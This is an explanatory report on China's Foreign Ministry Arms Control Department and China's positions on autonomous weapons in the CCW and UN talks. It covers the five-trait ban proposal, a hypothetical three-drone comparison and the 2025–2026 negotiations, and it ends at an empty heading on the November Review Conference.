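# China's Foreign Ministry Arms Control Department and its positions on military AI

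## What is the Arms Control Department, and who else speaks for China on military AI?

The Department of Arms Control (外交部军控司) handles disarmament, the spread of weapons and related export controls for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It has also taken on artificial intelligence, both civilian and military. Its head leads Chinese delegations at the United Nations, and most outsiders use its web pages to read what China says about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The department commands no weapons and does not set Chinese policy alone.

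China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on its English website that the department handles and reports on arms control, the spread of weapons, export controls and broader security questions. The department also "organizes the development of relevant policies" and the negotiation of treaties, works with other departments on individual cases and on compliance, and guides China's missions abroad on these subjects. Organizing the development of a policy is less than making it, and the ministry as a whole has a similarly limited role, since decisions come from higher up. The US-China Business Council, an association of American companies, noted in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2020) that the ministry carries out foreign policy and offers the central government "proposals and suggestions" on strategy.

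### Where governments discuss these weapons

Most of the talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its bans and restrictions are in attached protocols, which cover blinding lasers, incendiary weapons, landmines and other weapons, and states choose which protocols to join. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

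Since 2017 the parties have left autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva. Any party can send a delegation, and the delegates speak for their governments rather than as individual experts. The consensus rule applies there too.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. Every UN member has a seat, and the committee decides by majority vote. Each autumn in New York, it votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. The resolutions are not binding, but they record each government's position and can start new talks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how the discussion of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025. China prefers Geneva, and its 2025 *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic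 Debate on Conventional Weapons*, delivered to the First Committee, called the CCW, which meets there, the most suitable place to discuss the subject.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, underlies all these meetings and already applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether those duties are enough when software picks the target. China presents itself as a defender of this law. Its delegation to the First Committee pointed to an initiative that China launched in September 2024 with France, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others, which asks states to reaffirm their commitment to the law.

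### Origins in the nuclear treaties

The ministry created the department in autumn 1997. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) traces it to the treaties that China joined in the 1990s after years of denouncing them: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. China needed officials to negotiate these commitments, interpret them and make sure Chinese exporters kept to them. The ministry set up and then enlarged the department while the government was shrinking the rest of the bureaucracy, including the Foreign Ministry. Gill and Medeiros take this as a sign of how much Beijing had come to care about arms control.

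The department began with four divisions. The first covered nuclear issues, and the second covered chemical and biological weapons. The third handled conventional weapons and missiles, including China's position on landmines, and the fourth did research for the others. Autonomous weapons would have fallen to the third division, since they are discussed under the CCW, a treaty on conventional weapons. It is unclear whether that division still exists, because the ministry's current description of the department doesn't list its divisions.

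The department's first head was Sha Zukang, who had been China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva during the test ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996. Those negotiations are still the best-documented case of how the Foreign Ministry and the armed forces settle a dispute over arms control. According to Gill and Medeiros, people in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the nuclear weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign and needed more tests. China carried out six in 25 months during the talks. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and Sha was especially active in making that case to military leaders. The country's leaders sided with the ministry and signed, but they justified the choice by national interest, and Gill and Medeiros do not see it as a conversion to cooperative security.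 Some evidence also suggests that China's warhead programme was further along than outsiders thought, in which case China would have given up less by signing.

The ministry had less success over arms sales. When China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, the ministry seems to have urged caution. According to one former official, it proposed changes to the deal, but senior leaders overruled them because the sale was too lucrative to risk. Both episodes are decades old, and the PLA has reorganized since, but they make it hard to assume that a Foreign Ministry text on weapons simply records what the ministry wanted.

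### How AI entered its remit

The ministry now sorts the department's positions under eight headings. Two of them, "Information Security" and "Artificial Intelligence Issues", have no counterpart in the four divisions of the 1990s. China's official papers on arms control also cover more subjects than they used to. The 1995 white paper covered only global disarmament, weapons of mass destruction and cuts in conventional forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* identifies the larger number of subjects as the most striking change between that paper and the 2025 white paper.

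The ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page holds seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025, most of them about civilian AI. They include a position paper on AI ethics, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and a plan for helping other countries build up their AI capacity. Only one document, dated April 2025, has a title about military AI. It is China's submission to the UN on what the military use of AI means for international peace and security.

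The reason the Arms Control Department was given civilian AI is not documented. Its work on cyber security may be part of the reason. The department's *Activities* list includes spokespersons' remarks on cyberattacks alongside ordinary arms control consultations, and one item from March 2026 concerns the alleged American use of AI in cyberattacks on China. Because the department's officials already dealt with one digital technology with military uses, they were perhaps the obvious choice to handle AI.

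### The heads of the department and the ambassador in Geneva

The current director-general, Sun Xiaobo, was in the post by July 2023 and has spoken for China in the First Committee's general debate every October since. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun named four principles for military AI in October 2026: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Sun said that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" and that countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority".

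Sun is also Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry was using this title by October 2025, when its report *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) covered a speech by Sun. The coordinator's speeches are about AI in general. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, given in Xi'an in August 2026, Sun talked about open source, language models for less common languages and the restoration of the Terracotta Army. Sun also warned that some AI models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, but did not discuss weapons. Because the same official speaks for China on both AI as a public good and AI as a weapon, the title Sun is using helps show whether a remark can be quoted as military policy.

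In 2025 the ministry listed Li Chijiang and Wang Daxue as Sun's deputies. Li led the Chinese delegation to the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain (the third in the REAIM series), where he set out China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. By October 2026 the ministry's page named only Wang as deputy.

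The department's earlier heads include Liu Jieyi, who led it when it was still called the Department of Arms Control and Disarmament, and Fu Cong, Sun's predecessor. Fu became China's permanent representative to the UN in New York in 2024.

The other regular speaker is the Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva, who represents China at the Conference on Disarmament. China's 2025 *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* calls that body the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". Li Song was the ambassador in 2021, and Shen Jian is now. The department formally guides China's missions abroad, but the department and the ambassador seem to divide the work by level. For example, the ministry's 2026 list of *Statements and Documents* shows that Sun gave the opening policy speech at the spring review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty,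 while Shen spoke in the committees on nonproliferation and on peaceful nuclear energy.

AI followed the same pattern at the First Committee in October 2025, where Sun spoke in the general debate and Shen made the more detailed remarks on AI. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) said that the military use of AI could have far-reaching effects on strategic security, rules and ethics, and called for prudence, a "people-centred" approach and multilateral rule-making. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen presented China's position again in June 2026, at UN informal exchanges on military AI.

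### Who else has a say

The Ministry of National Defense speaks on military AI in its own name. In March 2026 a journalist asked its spokesperson Jiang Bin about reports that the US military had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang answered that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control and warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Sun used nearly the same wording on human control seven months later, and Li had used it in A Coruña. The two ministries have presumably agreed on the wording, but it is unclear which of them wrote it.

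The defence ministry also has its own channel to the Pentagon. The two militaries held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on November 2–3, 2026. The ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but does not mention AI.

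The PLA's influence behind the scenes is harder to judge. Gill and Medeiros attributed it to technical expertise, traditional political standing and certain senior officers, but said nobody outside understood its precise extent. The PLA already had its own arms control staff then, and one of its officers served on the Geneva delegation during the test ban talks. The armed forces and their suppliers also hold most of the technical knowledge about autonomous weapons, so there is little reason to think their influence has weakened.

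Wang Lei is the Foreign Ministry's Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs. The ministry posts Wang's speeches among the department's documents, alongside Sun's and Shen's, which suggests that Wang works closely with the department. China's permanent mission to the UN is in New York, where the First Committee meets and the General Assembly votes. Fu Cong, who headed the mission, knew the department from having worked there.

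China has mostly handled AI talks with the United States through offices other than the Arms Control Department. The ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side at the two governments' first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. By September 2026, trade negotiators were handling the subject. Vice-Premier He Lifeng headed the Chinese team that met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York, where the two sides also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the two countries agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue,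 with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

Scholars and retired officials from China and the United States also meet in semi-official "track two" dialogues, where they explore ideas that governments cannot yet discuss, then report back informally. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has taken part on the Chinese side. Fu's public position is close to the official one. In a 2025 speech in Paris, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu called for cooperation on AI safety and complained that some countries were trying to shut down the platforms for it. The Tsinghua centre also publishes scholars such as Sun Chenghao (no relation to the director-general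 is on record), whose *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) discusses the 2024 Geneva meeting and what might follow it. People like these can float proposals and test American reactions, but they cannot commit China to anything, and a proposal from Tsinghua is weak evidence of government policy until an official repeats it.

### Who writes the position papers

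China submitted its main papers on military AI to the UN and the CCW in its own name. They include a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI, a 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons and the April 2025 submission. The ministry posts the 2025 text on the department's pages without naming an author. The department's duties include organizing policy development and working with other departments, so its officials probably coordinated the drafting and the PLA probably commented. No public document confirms either guess.

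A text's appearance on the department's website is weak evidence that the department wrote it. The department announced the November 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* in its *Activities* list, but the paper was issued by the State Council Information Office, which publishes white papers for the whole government. The department's AI page includes the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which came out of an international conference. The evidence is stronger for the summary of Li Chijiang's remarks in A Coruña, which Geopolitechs attributes to the department by name.

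## Which autonomous weapons does China say it would ban?

China proposes to ban an autonomous weapon only if it has all five of these traits: it is lethal, runs without human control, kills indiscriminately, develops in ways people did not expect, and cannot be stopped once started. China developed this position in papers to the CCW in 2016, 2018 and 2022. The ban it now proposes is narrower than the one China seemed to support in 2016.

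### From a protocol on use to a list of traits

The CCW's parties met in December 2016 to review the treaty. In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China complained that states had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and noted that most of them denied such weapons existed. It wanted states to agree on a definition before anything else, which would mean deciding how to measure autonomy, how autonomous weapons differ from automatic and remote-controlled ones, and what part humans should play. China wanted strict wording on the human role and rejected "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners against these weapons prefer, as too vague.

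China doubted that lethal autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not make proportionate decisions about harm to civilians. It expected them to make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent, but saw a use for them in places under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. China thought the legal reviews that many governments already carry out on new weapons could not solve the problem, because they vary between countries and are not binding. It supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

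The 1995 blinding-laser protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't forbid developing or making them. A protocol on the same pattern would let a country build and stockpile autonomous weapons as long as it didn't use or transfer them.

China submitted its next paper, CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7, to the GGE in April 2018. In it, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by the five traits it still uses. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noticed that China no longer expressed support for a binding protocol. China called only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply, and warned against any prejudged outcome that might "impede the development of AI technology".

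Days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, asked about this position, the delegates said China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production, according to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then had 26 names. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected new law at the same meeting, so China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

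Rivals have little reason to rely on a country's promise not to use a weapon if that country can keep producing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them.

### The five traits

China gave the traits a different job in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), numbered CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6. In 2018 they had defined lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. Now they described only the weapons that China calls "unacceptable" and would prohibit. China would regulate the weapons that it calls "acceptable", and it left the definition of the whole group for later. The traits of an unacceptable weapon are:

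- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

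Paragraph 11 of the paper lists these as traits that unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to", so more could be added. Adding traits would probably narrow the ban, because in paragraph 12 China proposes banning weapons that have all five, again on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. If negotiators added a sixth trait on the same terms, a weapon would have to meet one more condition to be banned. An extra trait would widen the ban only if having that trait alone were enough for a weapon to be banned, and the paper has no provision for that.

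Two of the traits, autonomy and evolution, are hard to define. A person normally decides to launch an autonomous weapon and chooses what kind of target it should look for. If those choices are part of the "task", then hardly any weapon is autonomous in China's sense. Evolution depends on what people expected, and a manufacturer could always claim to have expected the result. A commenter on the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* also asked how evolution would apply to software that has an external memory or learns from a few examples. China acknowledged part of the problem by asking for more specific criteria for both traits.

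China says an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time and use it in a secure, reliable way, and it must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China's 2021 position paper on military AI has a slightly weaker suspension requirement, that "efforts must be made" to ensure that humans can suspend a weapon.

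China would let each country decide how to regulate its own acceptable weapons. It recommends training for the people who develop and use them, restraint in research, and exchanges of case studies and practice between governments. Leaving regulation to each country is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, in which China objected that national reviews vary between countries and bind nobody. The same is true of the national rules it proposed in 2022.

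### One drone in three versions

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target and explodes. Suppose a company makes three versions that all pick their own targets.

The operator of the recallable version watches it and can call it off until the last moment. The weapon is lethal but has none of the other traits, so China would not ban it. China would consider it acceptable if it were also reliable and could comply with humanitarian law.

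The radar hunter has no radio link, perhaps because the enemy would jam one, so nobody can control or stop it after launch. Its software never changes, and it attacks only one model of air-defence radar, which it recognizes by its signal. It is lethal, but it falls outside the ban because it doesn't kill indiscriminately and doesn't learn. It also fails the test for acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend it.

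The learning version has all five traits. It also has no radio link, it attacks anything that moves, and it changes its own behaviour after each encounter in ways its makers did not foresee.

| | Recallable version | Radar hunter | Learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
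| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| Under China's 2022 paper | Acceptable, if it complies with humanitarian law | Neither banned nor acceptable | Banned |

The radar hunter fits neither of the two categories China proposed for sorting autonomous weapons. States could outlaw every weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones, which would make the radar hunter illegal and China's position fairly strict. They could instead allow everything outside the ban, which would make the radar hunter legal and reduce the requirement that humans can always suspend a weapon to little more than advice. The 2022 paper doesn't make clear which of these China wants.

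Some other official definitions don't have this gap. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 official definitions. The Dutch definition of 2017 describes a weapon that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, after a human has decided to deploy it, and that no human can stop once the attack has begun. This fits the radar hunter almost exactly. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which would cover all three versions. A definition determines which weapons the negotiators discuss, though it doesn't ban them.

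### Is the ban too narrow, or deliberately vague?

Armies probably have little reason to want a weapon with all five traits. A drone that attacks regardless of target and ignores every order to stop would endanger the troops who launched it. Using it would also violate existing humanitarian law, even without a new treaty. The ban might still discourage someone from building one, but China would give up very little by accepting it.

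Kania made a similar criticism in 2018, arguing that a ban on weapons with all these traits could be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing autonomous weapons that lack even one of them. The ban would not cover a system with even limited human involvement and some ability to tell legitimate targets from others, or one with a failsafe that shuts it down after a malfunction.

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reached much the same conclusion eight years later, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Through the GGE's 2025 sessions, China kept its requirement that a weapon have all five traits to be banned. Mako thinks this leaves out a wide range of autonomous weapons that could still violate humanitarian law. They might, for example, fail to recognize civilians in a crowded place or misjudge whether an attack is proportionate. When software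 makes more of the decisions, it also becomes harder to say which commander is responsible.

Mako describes China as insisting on "meaningful human control", but China dismissed that phrase in 2016. The Chinese papers ask for "human control", which the 2022 paper explains mostly as the ability to manage a weapon and suspend it. Mako uses "meaningful human control" to mean that people keep enough judgment over the choice of target and the attack itself. An operator who supervises 50 drones and can halt any of them might meet China's requirement without judging any of the targets. Mako does recognize that China's position fits this kind of supervision better than a rule that a person must approve each attack.

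Other countries have also used narrow definitions. France said in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons have no link to the military chain of command and do not yet exist. The British definition required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard, writing in 2022, considered far beyond current AI and unlikely ever to arrive. They object to all definitions of this kind because governments can promise to ban imaginary weapons while continuing to develop real ones. AI has improved enough since 2022 that the British threshold looks less remote. The same is not true of the Chinese threshold, because better technology doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate or impossible to stop unless engineers build it that way.

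Critics also suspect that China is vague on purpose. Kania called its position strategic ambiguity and linked it to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", in which a country uses law to restrict its opponents while trying to avoid restrictions itself. By supporting a ban, China might pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion matters more, while staying free to develop the weapons. Kania offered this as a possibility and had no direct evidence of the motive. *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, a November 2023 analysis by Geopolitechs, gives a similar explanation, that China wants to appear peaceful, make its own autonomous weapons seem legitimate and limit the more advanced American ones.

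The suspicion was easier to justify in April 2018, when China submitted a paper that didn't mention a treaty and then asked for one within days. China has been more consistent since, proposing a legal instrument again in 2022 and, with the same five traits, in a May 2024 submission that appears in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The main remaining ambiguity concerns weapons like the radar hunter. China may have left it on purpose, or its drafters may have concentrated on the two extremes.

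### How China defends the definition

China's best argument is that general bans or restrictions could weaken a country's legitimate defences. It pointed out in 2022 that a weapon can be autonomous in some steps of an attack, from observing a target to deciding and acting, without being indiscriminate. Other governments share part of this concern about defence. Several told the United Nations that certain automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences should not count as lethal autonomous weapons, since armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy.

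A country that expects its enemy to jam radio signals has reason to want drones that work without them, such as the radar hunter. A ban on weapons that nobody can recall would prohibit such drones. But the same argument counts against China's own requirement that people be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time, so China can't easily use it to defend the narrow ban while keeping that requirement.

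China also says that the technology has both civilian and military uses, and that broad restrictions could interfere with the peaceful ones. This is a good reason to write rules for weapons rather than for software in general, but it is not a reason to ban only weapons that have all five traits. If a treaty required every armed drone to have a way to abort its attack, companies could go on making delivery drones as before.

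Since 2016, China has demanded that states define autonomous weapons first. In its 2024 submission, it warned that the more diffuse the discussion became, the more disagreements would emerge. Taddeo and Blanchard partly agree. Thirty states had reportedly endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons by August 2020, but without a shared idea of what those are, it is hard to identify which weapons to ban, let alone enforce a ban. Several states, however, told the United Nations that they could begin negotiations without an exact definition. If the GGE has to agree on a definition first, any government can hold up a treaty by rejecting each draft.

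Part of this dispute is over the word "lethal," which China wants to keep because the talks would otherwise spread to all autonomous weapons and become even harder to finish. Costa Rica and others answer that lethality depends on how soldiers use a weapon rather than on its design. The radar hunter, for example, targets a machine, but its explosion may kill the crew.

Chinese diplomats don't accept that the definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. The delegates thought that weapons with zero human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States, according to a passage from the article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They may well be right, but the radar hunter already has zero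 human oversight after launch, and the ban would not cover it. The delegates' answer justifies including autonomy, and perhaps impossibility of termination, in the definition, but not requiring that a weapon also kill indiscriminately and evolve.

Distrust of the United States may matter as much as any of these arguments. Geopolitechs reports a common view in China that Washington talks about arms control for autonomous weapons while doing all it can to bring AI into its armed forces. People who hold this view also doubt that the United States would stay in a treaty, because it withdrew from the one on intermediate-range missiles, so they have little reason to want a broad ban that only China might keep.

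### Would the ban affect the PLA?

The PLA expects war to become "intelligentized", with AI built into weapons, command and decision-making. Kania's 2018 list of several Chinese military projects is old, but it shows how the proposed ban would work in practice. On the day China's delegation in Geneva called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The PLA was also working on AI to help commanders make decisions and on "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which AI helps detect and jam enemy signals.

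The ban would probably cover none of these. Software that advises a commander carries no explosive and leaves the decision to a person. A jamming system might learn by itself, but it isn't lethal in China's sense. An armed swarm with no abort command could have the first three traits, but it would still fall outside the ban unless it also attacked without regard to targets and evolved beyond its makers' expectations.

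A 2011 entry in the PLA's dictionary of military terms, quoted by Kania, defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. If such a weapon works as intended, it is not indiscriminate, so it would normally lack one of the traits that China requires for a ban.

Mako wrote in 2026 that China is developing many of the capabilities that the ban leaves out, but didn't name a programme. The claim is plausible but hard to check without details of particular weapons. Even a video of a drone in flight doesn't show whether its operator can call it off or what its software treats as a target.

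The PLA has its own reasons to avoid weapons that it can't stop. Despite the criticism of China's diplomacy, Kania thought it unlikely that the PLA would use fully autonomous weapons. Its command culture is highly centralized, and it hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom. Kania expected it to be more comfortable with weapons under human supervision than with unsupervised ones.

China's defence ministry has also gone further than the proposed ban. Its spokesperson Wu Qian said in November 2023 that China wanted to ensure that the relevant weapon systems would always be under human control, according to Geopolitechs. The PLA could field a weapon like the radar hunter without violating the proposed ban, but doing so would be very hard to reconcile with Wu's statement.

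## How has China acted in UN talks and votes on autonomous weapons?

China has let the UN talks on autonomous weapons move forward, but it has not joined the states that want to start negotiating a treaty. It says it supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and wants the CCW to negotiate it. It abstained on General Assembly resolutions in 2023 and 2025. When the GGE cut down its final report in September 2026, diplomats blamed the United States and Russia. China's part in the cuts is unclear.

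### "When the conditions are mature"

In 2018 campaigners listed China among the countries calling for a ban, while France rejected new law. By September 2025 their positions had nearly reversed. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the GGE's draft text a good enough basis for negotiations. China did not sign it, but 39 CCW parties did, including France, Germany and Pakistan, along with three observer states.

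Support for the call for negotiations grew quickly, reaching more than 70 states by the end of the GGE's March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Brazil spoke for a similar group on August 31, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*). China was again absent from the group, as were the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Those five other countries' views on the draft differed a good deal, so a state's absence doesn't prove that it opposes a treaty.

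China said in its October 2025 statement to the First Committee that it would support negotiating a binding instrument in the CCW when conditions are mature. It wanted states to agree first on what lethal autonomous weapons are and which of them the instrument would cover. China gave no deadline, and it is unclear who would decide that conditions are mature.

The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, so China had little chance to elaborate. In a working paper for the meeting, China (2025) asked the parties to use the 2026 Review Conference to examine how well states were carrying out the convention, whether it still suited current conditions, and what to do next.

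### How the GGE's draft compares with China's ban

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. China accepted the mandate, as every party had to for it to be adopted. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025), by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, lists the five parts of the May 2025 version: a working characterization of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility.

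Like China's 2022 paper, the draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Nigeria described the June 2026 version as banning weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently anticipate and limit, and weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason. Any one of these faults would be enough for a ban, whereas China's paper would ban only weapons that have all five of the traits it lists.

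China's own edits to the draft are hard to trace because In den Bosch combined proposals from many delegations and held many of the consultations behind closed doors. But China is known to want to keep the disputed word "lethal" in the definition. The United States and Russia pressed for the same thing on August 31, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person" to the description of an attack because it thought weapons that only damage infrastructure were outside the GGE's mandate. Under that wording, a drone that destroys an unattended radar might not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. France objected that humanitarian law does not define lethality.

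The delegates also argued over weapons like the radar hunter, the drone in the previous section that attacks only one model of radar and cannot be recalled. The draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator, but it left out any weapon for which military personnel had already determined the specific target or "group of targets". The International Committee of the Red Cross feared that some governments would read "group" as a whole class, such as tanks in general. Pakistan similarly argued that a munition that searches a wide area for a category of object was the very kind of weapon that had led states to hold the talks.

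In den Bosch settled what "a group of targets" meant just before the GGE adopted its report, according to the United Nations transcript. It meant something like a particular formation that the personnel had picked out themselves. If they chose only a class of targets and the weapon found its own targets within that class, the weapon would count as autonomous. The radar hunter therefore falls within the GGE's characterization, although China's ban would not cover it.

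China joined the consensus on the report without contradicting its earlier papers. The characterization doesn't prohibit anything, and in 2022 China had put off defining the whole group of weapons. But China had complained since 2016 that states had no agreed definition, and the characterization gave them at least a working one.

### The New York consultations and the votes

General Assembly resolution 79/62, adopted in 2024, set up informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. They gave the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW a chance to take part. The sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and China spoke on the opening day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

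China therefore didn't boycott the New York talks, but five months later it still told the First Committee that the CCW was the most suitable forum. Many governments agree, including the United Kingdom, which argues that the CCW brings together the necessary legal, military and technical experts. The CCW also includes the main military powers, and a treaty without them would achieve little, but any of them can block a treaty there.

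The First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| First Committee vote | States in favour | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | Abstained | Against |
| November 2024 | 161 | Unconfirmed | Against |
| November 2025 | 156 | Abstained | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

China's preference for Geneva could explain the abstentions, since the resolutions gave the General Assembly a larger role. It explains the 2023 abstention less well, because the main request that year was for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and China submitted its own in 2024. Abstaining also let China avoid choosing between the large majority that wanted faster progress and Russia, which voted no.

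### The September 2026 report

The GGE's last session under its mandate began on August 31, 2026, and had 30 hours of meeting time. A majority of countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, two diplomatic sources told Reuters. According to a senior diplomat, the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States now preferred something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. Varella reports that the American delegation had already rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

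On September 3, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft. According to the UN transcript, he said he had removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things, and Brazil and Belgium also objected. Switzerland called what remained the minimum needed to move forward. Russia welcomed the draft but wanted more changes, and the United States wanted to correct how it stated the law.

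China did not speak that morning, but this is weak evidence about its role because In den Bosch moved the hardest paragraphs, on human judgment and control, to a closed meeting in the evening. China may have asked for cuts there, resisted them, or let others argue.

The next day, in the last formal session before adoption, Turkey said that the text created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China made no such reservation in that session. In den Bosch then suggested stopping the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore dated September 4, although the talks ended in the early hours of September 5, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

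Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down", but it still contains the working characterization, a requirement for "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. At a preparatory committee for the Review Conference the following week, Austria said that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Le Poidevin's sources had named only the United States and Russia, so there is no good evidence that China was one of them.

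China's statement to the preparatory committee was only a few sentences long. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China welcomed the report and supported the "continuous development of rules" on emerging technologies within the convention. It expected the Review Conference to agree by consensus on "a mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. Austria went further, arguing that another mandate just to discuss the subject would settle nothing and that the parties should start negotiating a protocol in November.

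The United Kingdom used similar wording to China's, saying it wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support". But China had said that a characterization, among other things, must come before negotiations on a binding instrument. The GGE had now agreed on one, and China still didn't ask for those negotiations.

### The November Review Conference

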